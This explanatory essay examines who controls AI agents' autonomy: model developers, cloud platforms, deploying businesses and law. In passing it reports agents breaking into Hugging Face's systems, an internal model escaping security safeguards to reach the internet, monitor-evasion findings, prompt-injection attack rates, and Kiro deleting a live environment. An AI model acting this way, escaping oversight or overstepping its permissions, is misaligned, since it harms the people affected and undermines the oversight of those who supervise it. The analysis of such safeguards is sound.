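OpenCode responded almost immediately by launching its own $200 plan, which reportedly reached Claude through a business API connection, and announcing that it was working with OpenAI. It soon released a version that accepted ChatGPT subscriptions, and some people cancelled their Claude subscriptions, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

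On April 4, Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw usage under its subscriptions and said it would extend the rule to all outside scaffolds. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said Anthropic had to manage its capacity and was putting customers of its own products and API first. Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee and offered discounts of up to 30% on prepaid usage.

Some users reported that their costs rose by 10 to 50 times. The Next Web put the cost of a heavily used OpenClaw agent at $1,000 to $5,000 a day at API prices, though probably only extreme cases cost that much. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst who used the agent for coding, document review and other daily work reported paying $25 to $50 a day. That is $750 to $1,500 a month, still far more than a subscription.

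Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product and then locking out open source. He had joined OpenAI in February, and he said an attempt to negotiate delayed the change by only a week. The timing looks suspicious, but Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also struggling to get enough computing power. Both explanations can be true, because a company short of computing power has to turn some customers away and has an obvious reason to start with those using a competitor's product.

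In May, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would cover outside scaffolds again, but from a separate monthly credit charged at API prices. Zed, whose code editor the change affected, listed the credits as $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan. The $200 credit would have lasted the Forrester analyst four to eight days. Some people replied angrily on X that they were switching to Codex, and OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of it. Public complaints are weak evidence of how many people left, but OpenAI evidently thought it could persuade some to switch.

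Anthropic paused the plan on June 15, the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that outside apps would continue to draw on subscription limits for now. But a July blog post, Invidious Musings' *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), reports that its author logged in to Pi, an outside coding agent, with a Claude plan and saw a warning that the usage would cost extra per token. In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to some of its plans.

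Anthropic allows subscription logins only in its own apps and requires outside products to use API keys. It may enforce this without notice. Platforms that offer Claude Code to their customers must also run it unmodified.

### What the cut-offs mean for restraint

Anthropic can clearly refuse to serve a company, recognize at least some outside scaffolds, and charge much more for using them. A developer that wanted to restrain autonomy could use the same methods, for example by reserving its cheap plans for scaffolds that require approval before an agent spends money or deletes files. Developers can already attach conditions to the scaffold as well as the model, as Anthropic does by forbidding users to modify Claude Code.

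But Anthropic didn't use these powers to restrain autonomy. It still allowed an OpenClaw agent with full access to someone's email and no approvals, as long as its owner paid API prices. The higher price probably discouraged some people from running agents overnight, but it applied to supervised agents too, as a spending cap would, and it had little effect on anyone who could easily afford it.

The quick switch to OpenAI is the bigger problem for anyone who hopes one developer can restrain agents alone. OpenAI welcomed customers whom Anthropic had refused for business reasons, and it could have done the same if Anthropic had refused them for safety reasons. If both companies had set the same condition, OpenCode's users would have had fewer good alternatives.

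A developer that sells agents will also have trouble convincing people that a restriction on other agents is about safety. Suppose Anthropic banned scaffolds that skip approvals, while Claude Code kept a mode in which a second model approves actions instead of a person. Anthropic might believe that its reviewer was safer, but OpenCode's makers would have good reason to suspect that Anthropic was protecting its own product. The ban would be more believable if Anthropic published a test for scaffolds and applied it to Claude Code too.

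### The Model Context Protocol and open toolkits

Developers have also made outside scaffolds easier to build. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Without a shared standard, the builder of each scaffold had to write separate code for every service, so connecting ten scaffolds to 50 services could take 500 pieces of software. With MCP, each scaffold needs to support the protocol once, and each service needs one program, called a server, that offers its tools in the standard format, for a total of 60.

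A calendar company, for example, might publish a server with tools for reading and adding appointments. The scaffold gets a list of these tools from the server and adds them to the list it sends the model. When the model requests a new appointment, the scaffold forwards the request and the server carries it out. The model can be Claude, GPT or an open-weight model, because the calendar company's server communicates only with the scaffold.

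MCP makes it easier for outsiders to give an agent permissions, but gives Anthropic no control over which ones they choose. The scaffold can still require a person's approval before each call, and a calendar company can leave out a tool for deleting appointments. OpenClaw added MCP Apps, an extension of the protocol, in its October 2026 release.

The Claude Agent SDK lets outside programmers build their own agents with the software behind Claude Code. The command "claude -p" lets a program run Claude Code without anyone at the keyboard. OpenAI has publicly supported the use of outside tools with its subscriptions. Developers have good commercial reasons to be this open. They earn money from API usage no matter who wrote the scaffold, and a tool that somebody builds for OpenClaw may also work in Claude Code.

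People can also keep a developer's scaffold and replace its model. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports that some programmers run Claude Code with cheaper models, including OpenAI's. These programmers still get Anthropic's default permissions, but Anthropic can no longer stop the agent.

### Agents inside the laboratories

When a developer's own staff use its agents, the company is both developer and deployer, so it makes every decision about their autonomy. No outside supplier can refuse it a model, and it can use models that nobody outside the company has.

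This work is already a large part of what the companies do. In a securities filing reported by Infobae in October 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The second figure is better evidence of autonomy, because an agent can write nearly all of a program while an engineer directs and checks every step. But it is less certain, because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Humans also still supervised the work that Claude led.

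OpenAI has published more about how it monitors its internal agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes keeping models in sandboxes during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring them closely once staff begin to use them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring. Probes check the model's internal activity for signs of trouble, a second model reviews its behavior, and an investigative agent and further automated checks follow up before people respond.

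OpenAI also paused its limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods, after staff saw unwanted behavior that earlier tests hadn't caught. It restored limited access after adding safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer.

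These pauses are strong evidence that a developer can restrain agents quickly when it also deploys them. OpenAI didn't have to persuade any customers, and nobody could move the work to another model without its consent. But OpenAI also decided for itself when to end each pause, and outsiders mostly have to rely on its account of what happened.

In one exception, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research had deep access to OpenAI's monitoring system, as it stood in July, for a three-week test. METR reported in October that the researchers had found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors, and that OpenAI wasn't monitoring any reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

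## Whether developers restrain autonomy or promote it

OpenAI has paused its own agents when they misbehaved, but a developer that restrains customers' agents loses sales. Premise 4 of the case for restraint is that developers are willing to do it anyway. Their record differs across three kinds of restraint. A developer can hold back capability by delaying or withholding a model. It can forbid particular uses, such as weapons. It can also limit autonomy whatever the task, by requiring a person to approve an agent's steps or by capping how long it runs unattended. Developers have clearly held back capability and forbidden some uses, occasionally at great loss to themselves. They have limited autonomy mostly inside their own companies and through default settings, which have been getting looser.

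### What developers gain from autonomy

An agent that doesn't need someone at the keyboard can work 24 hours a day instead of about eight, which triples the work a customer might pay for. Approvals also limit how many agents one person can run, a number otherwise limited by the customer's budget. If each agent asks a question every two minutes and each answer takes 15 seconds, one person can keep at most eight agents running, and only by doing nothing else.

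High scores on long tasks help sell models, but customers get much less out of a model's ability to do long tasks if the agent keeps stopping to ask for permission. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for a book about the dangers of AI, says laboratories are making AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Users do seem to want it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. If Anthropic had insisted on the checks, some of those users would probably have switched to a product that didn't.

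Anthropic now also has public shareholders to satisfy. Its initial public offering in November 2026 raised $81 billion, the largest on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

Some incentives work against autonomy. A subscriber on a flat fee costs the developer more the longer an agent runs, and the developer may lose a customer if an agent deletes that company's database. So developers have good commercial reasons to want agents that run for a long time without accidents, which is different from wanting people to supervise them.

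### Gwern's argument

In 2016, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would push AI toward autonomy. A tool AI only computes and advises, leaving a person to approve and carry out every action, while an agent AI acts by itself. Because people are slow and expensive, Gwern expected businesses that let their AI act by itself to outcompete those that don't. Gwern, who wrote that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems", also expected agent AIs to become more intelligent than tool AIs, because an AI that can take actions can choose what data to learn from, how long to think and which outside resources to consult.

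The claim about learning looked doubtful in 2023, when language models had gained most of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text. It looks more plausible now that developers train models on long tasks with tools.

The weakest premise is that an AI that learns by acting must also be free to act when it works for a customer. A developer can train a model in a sandbox, where its mistakes harm nobody, and the customer can still require approval for every payment. Training of this kind is a reason to expect agents to become more capable, but not to expect them to work unsupervised.

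The economic argument is stronger, but it applies more to some actions than others. Two minutes of a manager's time is easier to justify for a million-dollar transfer than for renaming a file. Trading firms let programs trade without human approval but strictly limit what the programs can do. Competition should therefore eliminate approvals for routine steps much sooner than approvals for rare and expensive ones. The exception is when a mistake harms somebody else. The man whose agent cancelled a stranger's gym reservation had no financial reason to pay for a check that would have protected the stranger.

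### Auto mode in Claude Code

With Claude Code's manual approvals, users couldn't "kick off a large task and walk away", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. They could turn the checks off, but then nothing would stop a destructive command. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a middle path, in which a second model approves actions instead of the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure. The agent can read files and edit the current project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer. A quick first check answers only yes or no, and errs toward blocking. If it blocks the action, a second check reasons about the action before deciding. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. After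 three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval.

In Anthropic's first published tests of auto mode, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that its user hadn't authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who reads every request carefully, and that it shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

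Anthropic defends auto mode by arguing that few people read approval prompts carefully. Users approved 93% of the prompts by its earlier count and 97% by August 2026. These figures are weak evidence by themselves, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. So Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

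This is strong evidence that frequent prompts offer little protection. Auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands and the testers let through 86%, so an agent in auto mode would have to try nearly eight times as many to do as much damage. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This also favors auto mode, but the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

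How much the reviewer adds depends on the model it is reviewing. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried to hijack coding agents with instructions hidden in what they read. With permission checks off, only 0.09% of the attacks worked on Anthropic's newest models, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. None worked in auto mode. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attacks worked in Codex with full access, and 5.8% worked when Codex's own reviewer was on.

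A developer could also keep a person involved by asking a few important questions and leaving only the trivial ones to a model. In Anthropic's figures, users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude shows them for approval, so people seem to pay more attention when the question is important.

On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps too. Anthropic advertised the change partly as a way to leave Claude running for hours, and said that business users of auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes (though early adopters may have been more productive anyway). Nuro, one of the customers it cited, runs research agents overnight and has changes ready for review by morning.

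Anthropic changed the default to a more autonomous setting for everyone who had never chosen one, although users can switch back. Auto mode has probably prevented accidents for the average user. It is also a good example of a developer making its agent safer by relying less on the user.

Agents that browse the web started out with stricter rules. When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, the agent asked its user to approve significant actions, such as placing an order or sending an email, and declined some tasks, such as bank transactions. Rules like these restrain autonomy itself, because they apply even when the user's purpose is innocent. But they reliably bind only people who use the developer's own product.

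### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has been much less flexible about weapons. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It said AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

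Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and demanded that Anthropic accept the new terms by February 27. He said that if it refused, the department might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, or label the company a supply chain risk, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the department would be treating Anthropic as essential to national security if it used the Act and as a danger if it applied the label.

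Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Hegseth publicly directed the department to apply the label, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Citing the court's opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he made the label formal on March 3 and that three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump also banned Anthropic across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

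The government held that a supplier shouldn't control military operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that this control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". OpenAI accepted contract language that added little to the existing rules on autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon had another frontier developer to turn to.

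Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility that a restricted model could shut down during a military operation.

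Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). As of November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

This dispute is the best evidence for premise 4. Anthropic has kept the restriction even though it says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business shortly before it went public. But the restriction covers only one use of autonomous agents, and the company's objection to that use could stop applying when the technology improves. The restriction also kept only Claude out of autonomous weapons. If any developer is willing to supply the military on looser terms, another developer's refusal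 may affect who gets the contract more than what the military does.

### Delays in training and release

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026) called for laws to slow frontier development and described steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay.

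Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and had limited its employees' use of one model, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help make future models more capable, and that this wait could become longer.

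Like Anthropic, OpenAI has slowed down. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorization.

The six-week delay to pretraining will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because research continues in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that projects a median postponement of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

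The 14-day wait could have a larger effect, because it would apply again to each new model. The group projects that if the wait stayed in force throughout the period when AI increasingly automates AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Lifland calls the wait "non-negligible" but recommends a much longer one.

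These estimates also make the delay look less harmful to Anthropic. In his essay, Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But if the delay sets back Anthropic's eventual capabilities by only a few days, the main drawback is that customers get the next model later.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay is real. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Outside evaluators, including METR, may be able to check, because Anthropic has given them the kind of access its employees have.

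None of these measures requires anyone to supervise a customer's agent. The 14-day wait comes closest to limiting autonomy, because it keeps a new model out of one kind of work inside Anthropic. After that, the company can let the model do any amount of that work.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. That decision is evidence against premise 4, because a commitment does little if the company can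 withdraw it before it becomes burdensome.

In an essay published 12 days later, Amodei defends Anthropic's record. He writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that other developers copy its good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then usually take more interest in it. If this works as well as Amodei believes, one developer's restraint can spread to others, whereas premise 4 would fail if developers copied only each other's loosened limits.

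*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that this can happen but points out that Anthropic also has to stay near the front to have much influence, which encourages rivals to speed up. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. That seems fair, given that Anthropic kept its restriction on autonomous weapons after the government punished it, dropped its commitment to pause, and nine months later voluntarily delayed a training run. In January, Anthropic will decide for itself whether its security and alignment are good enough to start that run.

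## Cloud platforms and businesses that deploy agents

An online shop, rather than a model developer such as Anthropic, decides how large a refund its agent may issue without approval, and it often sets that limit with software from a cloud company. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells AgentCore, a set of tools for building and controlling agents. Microsoft and Google sell rival platforms, such as Copilot Studio and Gemini Enterprise. Because developers mostly leave supervision to their customers, how restrained an agent is depends a lot on the limits those customers choose and whether anyone can get around them.

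### Setting up a refund agent

Suppose a large retailer wants an agent that reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The table shows one plausible way to divide the decisions.

| Decision | Example | Who at the retailer makes it | Who else can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A Claude model | Engineers | The model's developer and AWS |
| Identity | The agent's own account, "refund-agent" | IT administrators | AWS |
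| Data connections | Orders and refunds, but not payroll | Engineers and the managers responsible for the data | Companies that run the connected systems |
| Spending limit | Less than $500 per refund | Finance or compliance staff | The payment company |
| Approval threshold | An employee approves refunds of $100 or more | The customer-service manager | The model's developer, through its usage policy |
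| Logging | A record of every request and its outcome | Security staff | AWS, through what its software can record |
| Shutdown | One rule that blocks all refunds | Operations staff | The model's developer and AWS, which can both cut off the agent |

The spending limit comes from AWS's documentation. In AgentCore, the agent sends its tool calls to a gateway, a program that checks each one against the customer's rules before passing it on. A sample rule in AWS's toolkit guide lets the user "refund-agent" process a refund only if the amount is under $500. Another AWS example tests the rule with a $750 refund, which the gateway should reject.

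The rules are separate from the agent's code, so security, compliance and operations teams can change them without asking the agent's programmers, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The teams can write a rule in ordinary English, and the software translates it into Cedar, AWS's language for access rules.

A customer might talk the agent into promising $750, but the gateway would still block the payment. The limit also stays in place if the retailer replaces Claude with another model, so the retailer doesn't need a developer's help to enforce it.

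AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that once a customer starts using these rules, AgentCore denies any action by default unless a rule permits it. A rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. Operations staff could therefore stop all refunds by adding one rule, while still letting the agent answer questions about deliveries.

But the customer has to turn this protection on by attaching a set of rules to the gateway, which then blocks everything by default. According to AWS's security blog, the rules cover tool traffic routed through the gateway, so the $500 limit doesn't apply if an engineer gives the agent a password that works directly on the payment system.

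The sample rule also checks each refund separately, so it would allow 200 refunds of $499 in one night, totaling $99,800, or a $750 refund split in two. To prevent this, the retailer's refund software would have to track the total refunded for each order and each day.

The approval threshold also takes some extra work, because a Cedar rule can only permit or forbid an action, not send it to a manager. The retailer could lower the agent's limit to $100 and give it a second tool that puts larger refunds in a queue for an employee. AWS supplies the components, but the retailer decides whether a person reviews any refunds.

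### How far business agents go before a person steps in

Few businesses publish their agents' settings, so for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents, between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had an agent in production or a pilot, and 60 of these reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. The number was at most 10 for 68% of them and fewer than five for 47%.

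Sixteen of the 20 teams they interviewed had also laid out the agent's work in advance. One agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. It completes each part by itself but can't change the plan. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox where automated tests checked the agent's work.

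The teams also restricted the agents' permissions. One agent that investigated outages could write bug reports for engineers but couldn't change the live system. Another had the same access rights as the employee using it.

Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, but they seem to have restrained their agents mainly for their own reasons. Reliability was their biggest problem, and they kept runs short partly because an agent's plans were hard to predict. This is good evidence that many businesses will limit autonomy without a developer requiring it.

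These percentages are rough, though. The 68% figure comes from 60 answers, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 56% to 80%. The sample also wasn't random. Pan and colleagues recruited people through their own networks and at events about building agents, so the data probably leaves out businesses where someone set up an agent informally, such as by connecting one to the payment system in an afternoon. They caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

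The results are also a year old. Models can now handle much longer tasks, so teams that kept runs short because their agents were unreliable may have less reason to. Pan and colleagues think frequent human involvement could last as a deliberate design choice. That seems most likely for jobs like the insurance approvals, where a mistake may not show up for weeks. In programming, where tests catch many mistakes within minutes, users were already letting agents run longer.

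### What Anthropic can measure

Anthropic could follow entire Claude Code sessions for its study of autonomy in practice. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) went from under 25 minutes to over 45, then shortened slightly. They lengthened steadily rather than jumping with each new model release. Better models alone should have caused jumps, so users were probably also giving more freedom to models they already had.

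People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had reached about 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so everyone who used automatic approval had changed the setting. A cautious default therefore seems to restrain an agent's new users more than its heaviest users. Some of the difference could be because people who trusted Claude from the beginning were more likely to reach 750 sessions.

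Anthropic knows much less about agents that other companies build on its API. It has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same job, so it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls and had Claude judge each one from its context. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest (87%).

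These estimates could be wrong in either direction. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgments, Claude had sometimes found human involvement where there was none, which would make the 73% too high. But supervision can be missing from the API data, such as when an employee rejects a refund that the agent has queued.

The sample also counts tool calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that makes 500 calls on a job counts for 100 times as much as a refund agent that makes five. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. To protect privacy, Anthropic left out groups of similar actions that came from too few customers, which could hide the most unusual agents. Its data doesn't cover agents running on GPT, Gemini or open-weight models.

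Pan and colleagues had far less data but more context, because they asked people who knew exactly how their agents were set up.

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, an AWS service went down for 13 hours. Anonymous employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, was to blame. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* relays their account that Kiro was working autonomously on a problem and chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to approve changes before it pushes them, but this time it had its operator's permissions, which somebody had mistakenly made too broad.

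Amazon instead blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", according to a spokesperson quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon described the interruption as brief and extremely limited. It affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, according to the company's statement in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. Amazon also denied that a second outage had happened and said the same mistake could occur with any developer tool or with a person typing commands.

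The two accounts of what went wrong are mostly compatible. Kiro's permissions were too broad, which allowed it to delete the environment, and it chose deletion as the best solution. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live service to fix a problem with it, so a more cautious model might also have prevented the outage.

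Permissions still seem to have mattered more. Correcting them prevents the same deletion whatever model the agent uses, while better training only makes it less likely. Amazon's response fits this, since it added safeguards including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. An agent with its own identity, like the one in AWS's refund example, also wouldn't automatically inherit all of its operator's permissions.

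Amazon has an interest in blaming the settings because it sells Kiro to other companies. But even if the settings were at fault, Amazon would still be responsible, because it built the agent, ran the cloud and deployed the agent there. If an outside customer had made the same mistake, the customer and Amazon would have shared responsibility, and the dispute over blame would probably have been harder to settle.

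### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon has also tried to control agents that it neither builds nor deploys. Comet, Perplexity's web browser, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon with the user's account. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents weren't welcome. It wanted the assistant at least to identify itself in the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to each website, so that Amazon could block it, but Perplexity chose not to. According to PPC Land, Amazon says that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly disguised the assistant.

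Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mainly an anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Perplexity called the lawsuit bullying, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. The court reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorized the access, even if the customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The order was on hold during the appeal.

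On August 4, the appeals court threw out the order. Judge Milan Smith's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), depends on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The law punishes "whoever" does so without authorization, which means a person or a company, and the court considered the assistant a tool. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, the court reasoned that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

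The court treated the person who sets the task as the one who acts, even though the software chooses each click. But it deliberately kept the ruling narrow, leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable in some other way and whether a company that controlled its agent more closely would count as accessing the site itself. The court also noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

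Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost again on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then turned to contract law. On September 21, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The case continues.

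The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had agreed to. Meta had refused Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It complains that Meta's Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

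Amazon blocked Muse even though Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself. A big website can evidently recognize some agents that don't identify themselves, though a small shop might not have the staff to keep trying. A website can also have reasons for blocking agents that are unrelated to safety. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025, and it objects that outside agents bypass the personalized recommendations on its pages. The appeals court found only weak evidence that Comet's assistant put Amazon at risk of losing customers or having security problems.

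### Whether deployers are the real deciders

A business that deploys an agent usually has more direct control over permissions and approvals than anyone else. The refund limit, the outage agent that can't change a live system and Amazon's new peer reviews all came from deployers. But deployers choose among models and tools that other companies supply, and they can't always make their employees follow the rules.

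Developers can change how an agent behaves without changing its permissions. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed found that a newer model broke their agents, because they had fitted their prompts and tests to the old one. At least one team kept old models running alongside the new ones, which is possible with a closed model only while the developer or a cloud company keeps offering it. After an update, the retailer's agent might become more generous with refunds under $100, and the gateway's rules would still allow them.

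How much a platform restricts its customers depends on the customers' engineers. Seventeen of the 20 teams had written their own scaffolds instead of using an outside framework, and a team like that can also build its own approval queue. A small business that buys a finished refund agent is limited to the settings the vendor offers, and probably keeps most of the defaults.

Employees are harder to control. An employee could open the company's refund page in a browser like Comet and tell its AI assistant to clear the backlog. The assistant would work through the employee's account, so the rule for "refund-agent" wouldn't apply, and the company might not be able to distinguish it from an employee working unusually fast. The company could ban such browsers on its own computers, or put the same limits on employees' accounts as on the agent's. Otherwise it would have Amazon's problem of recognizing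 an agent that doesn't identify itself.

These controls also depend on the deployer wanting them. The retailer loses money when its agent makes a bad refund, so it has a reason to set and enforce a limit. The deployer of MJ Rathbun, the OpenClaw agent that attacked a volunteer programmer, could have required approval before the agent published anything, but had little to lose and did not do so.

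## How law divides the decision, and the case against concentrating it

Law can penalize careless deployers, or it can put duties on developers, who are easier to find. The European Union divides the duties among companies along the supply chain. The US government has recently acted through a few developers instead.

### Roles in the EU's AI Act

Three roles in the AI Act matter most for agents. A company that trains a general-purpose model and puts it on the market, as Anthropic does with Claude, is a model provider. A company that sells a finished AI product under its own name is a system provider. Under the definition in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, a deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". A company that modifies a system and then uses it is both a provider and a deployer,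 according to Shoosmiths' *EU AI Act defining key roles in the value chain*.

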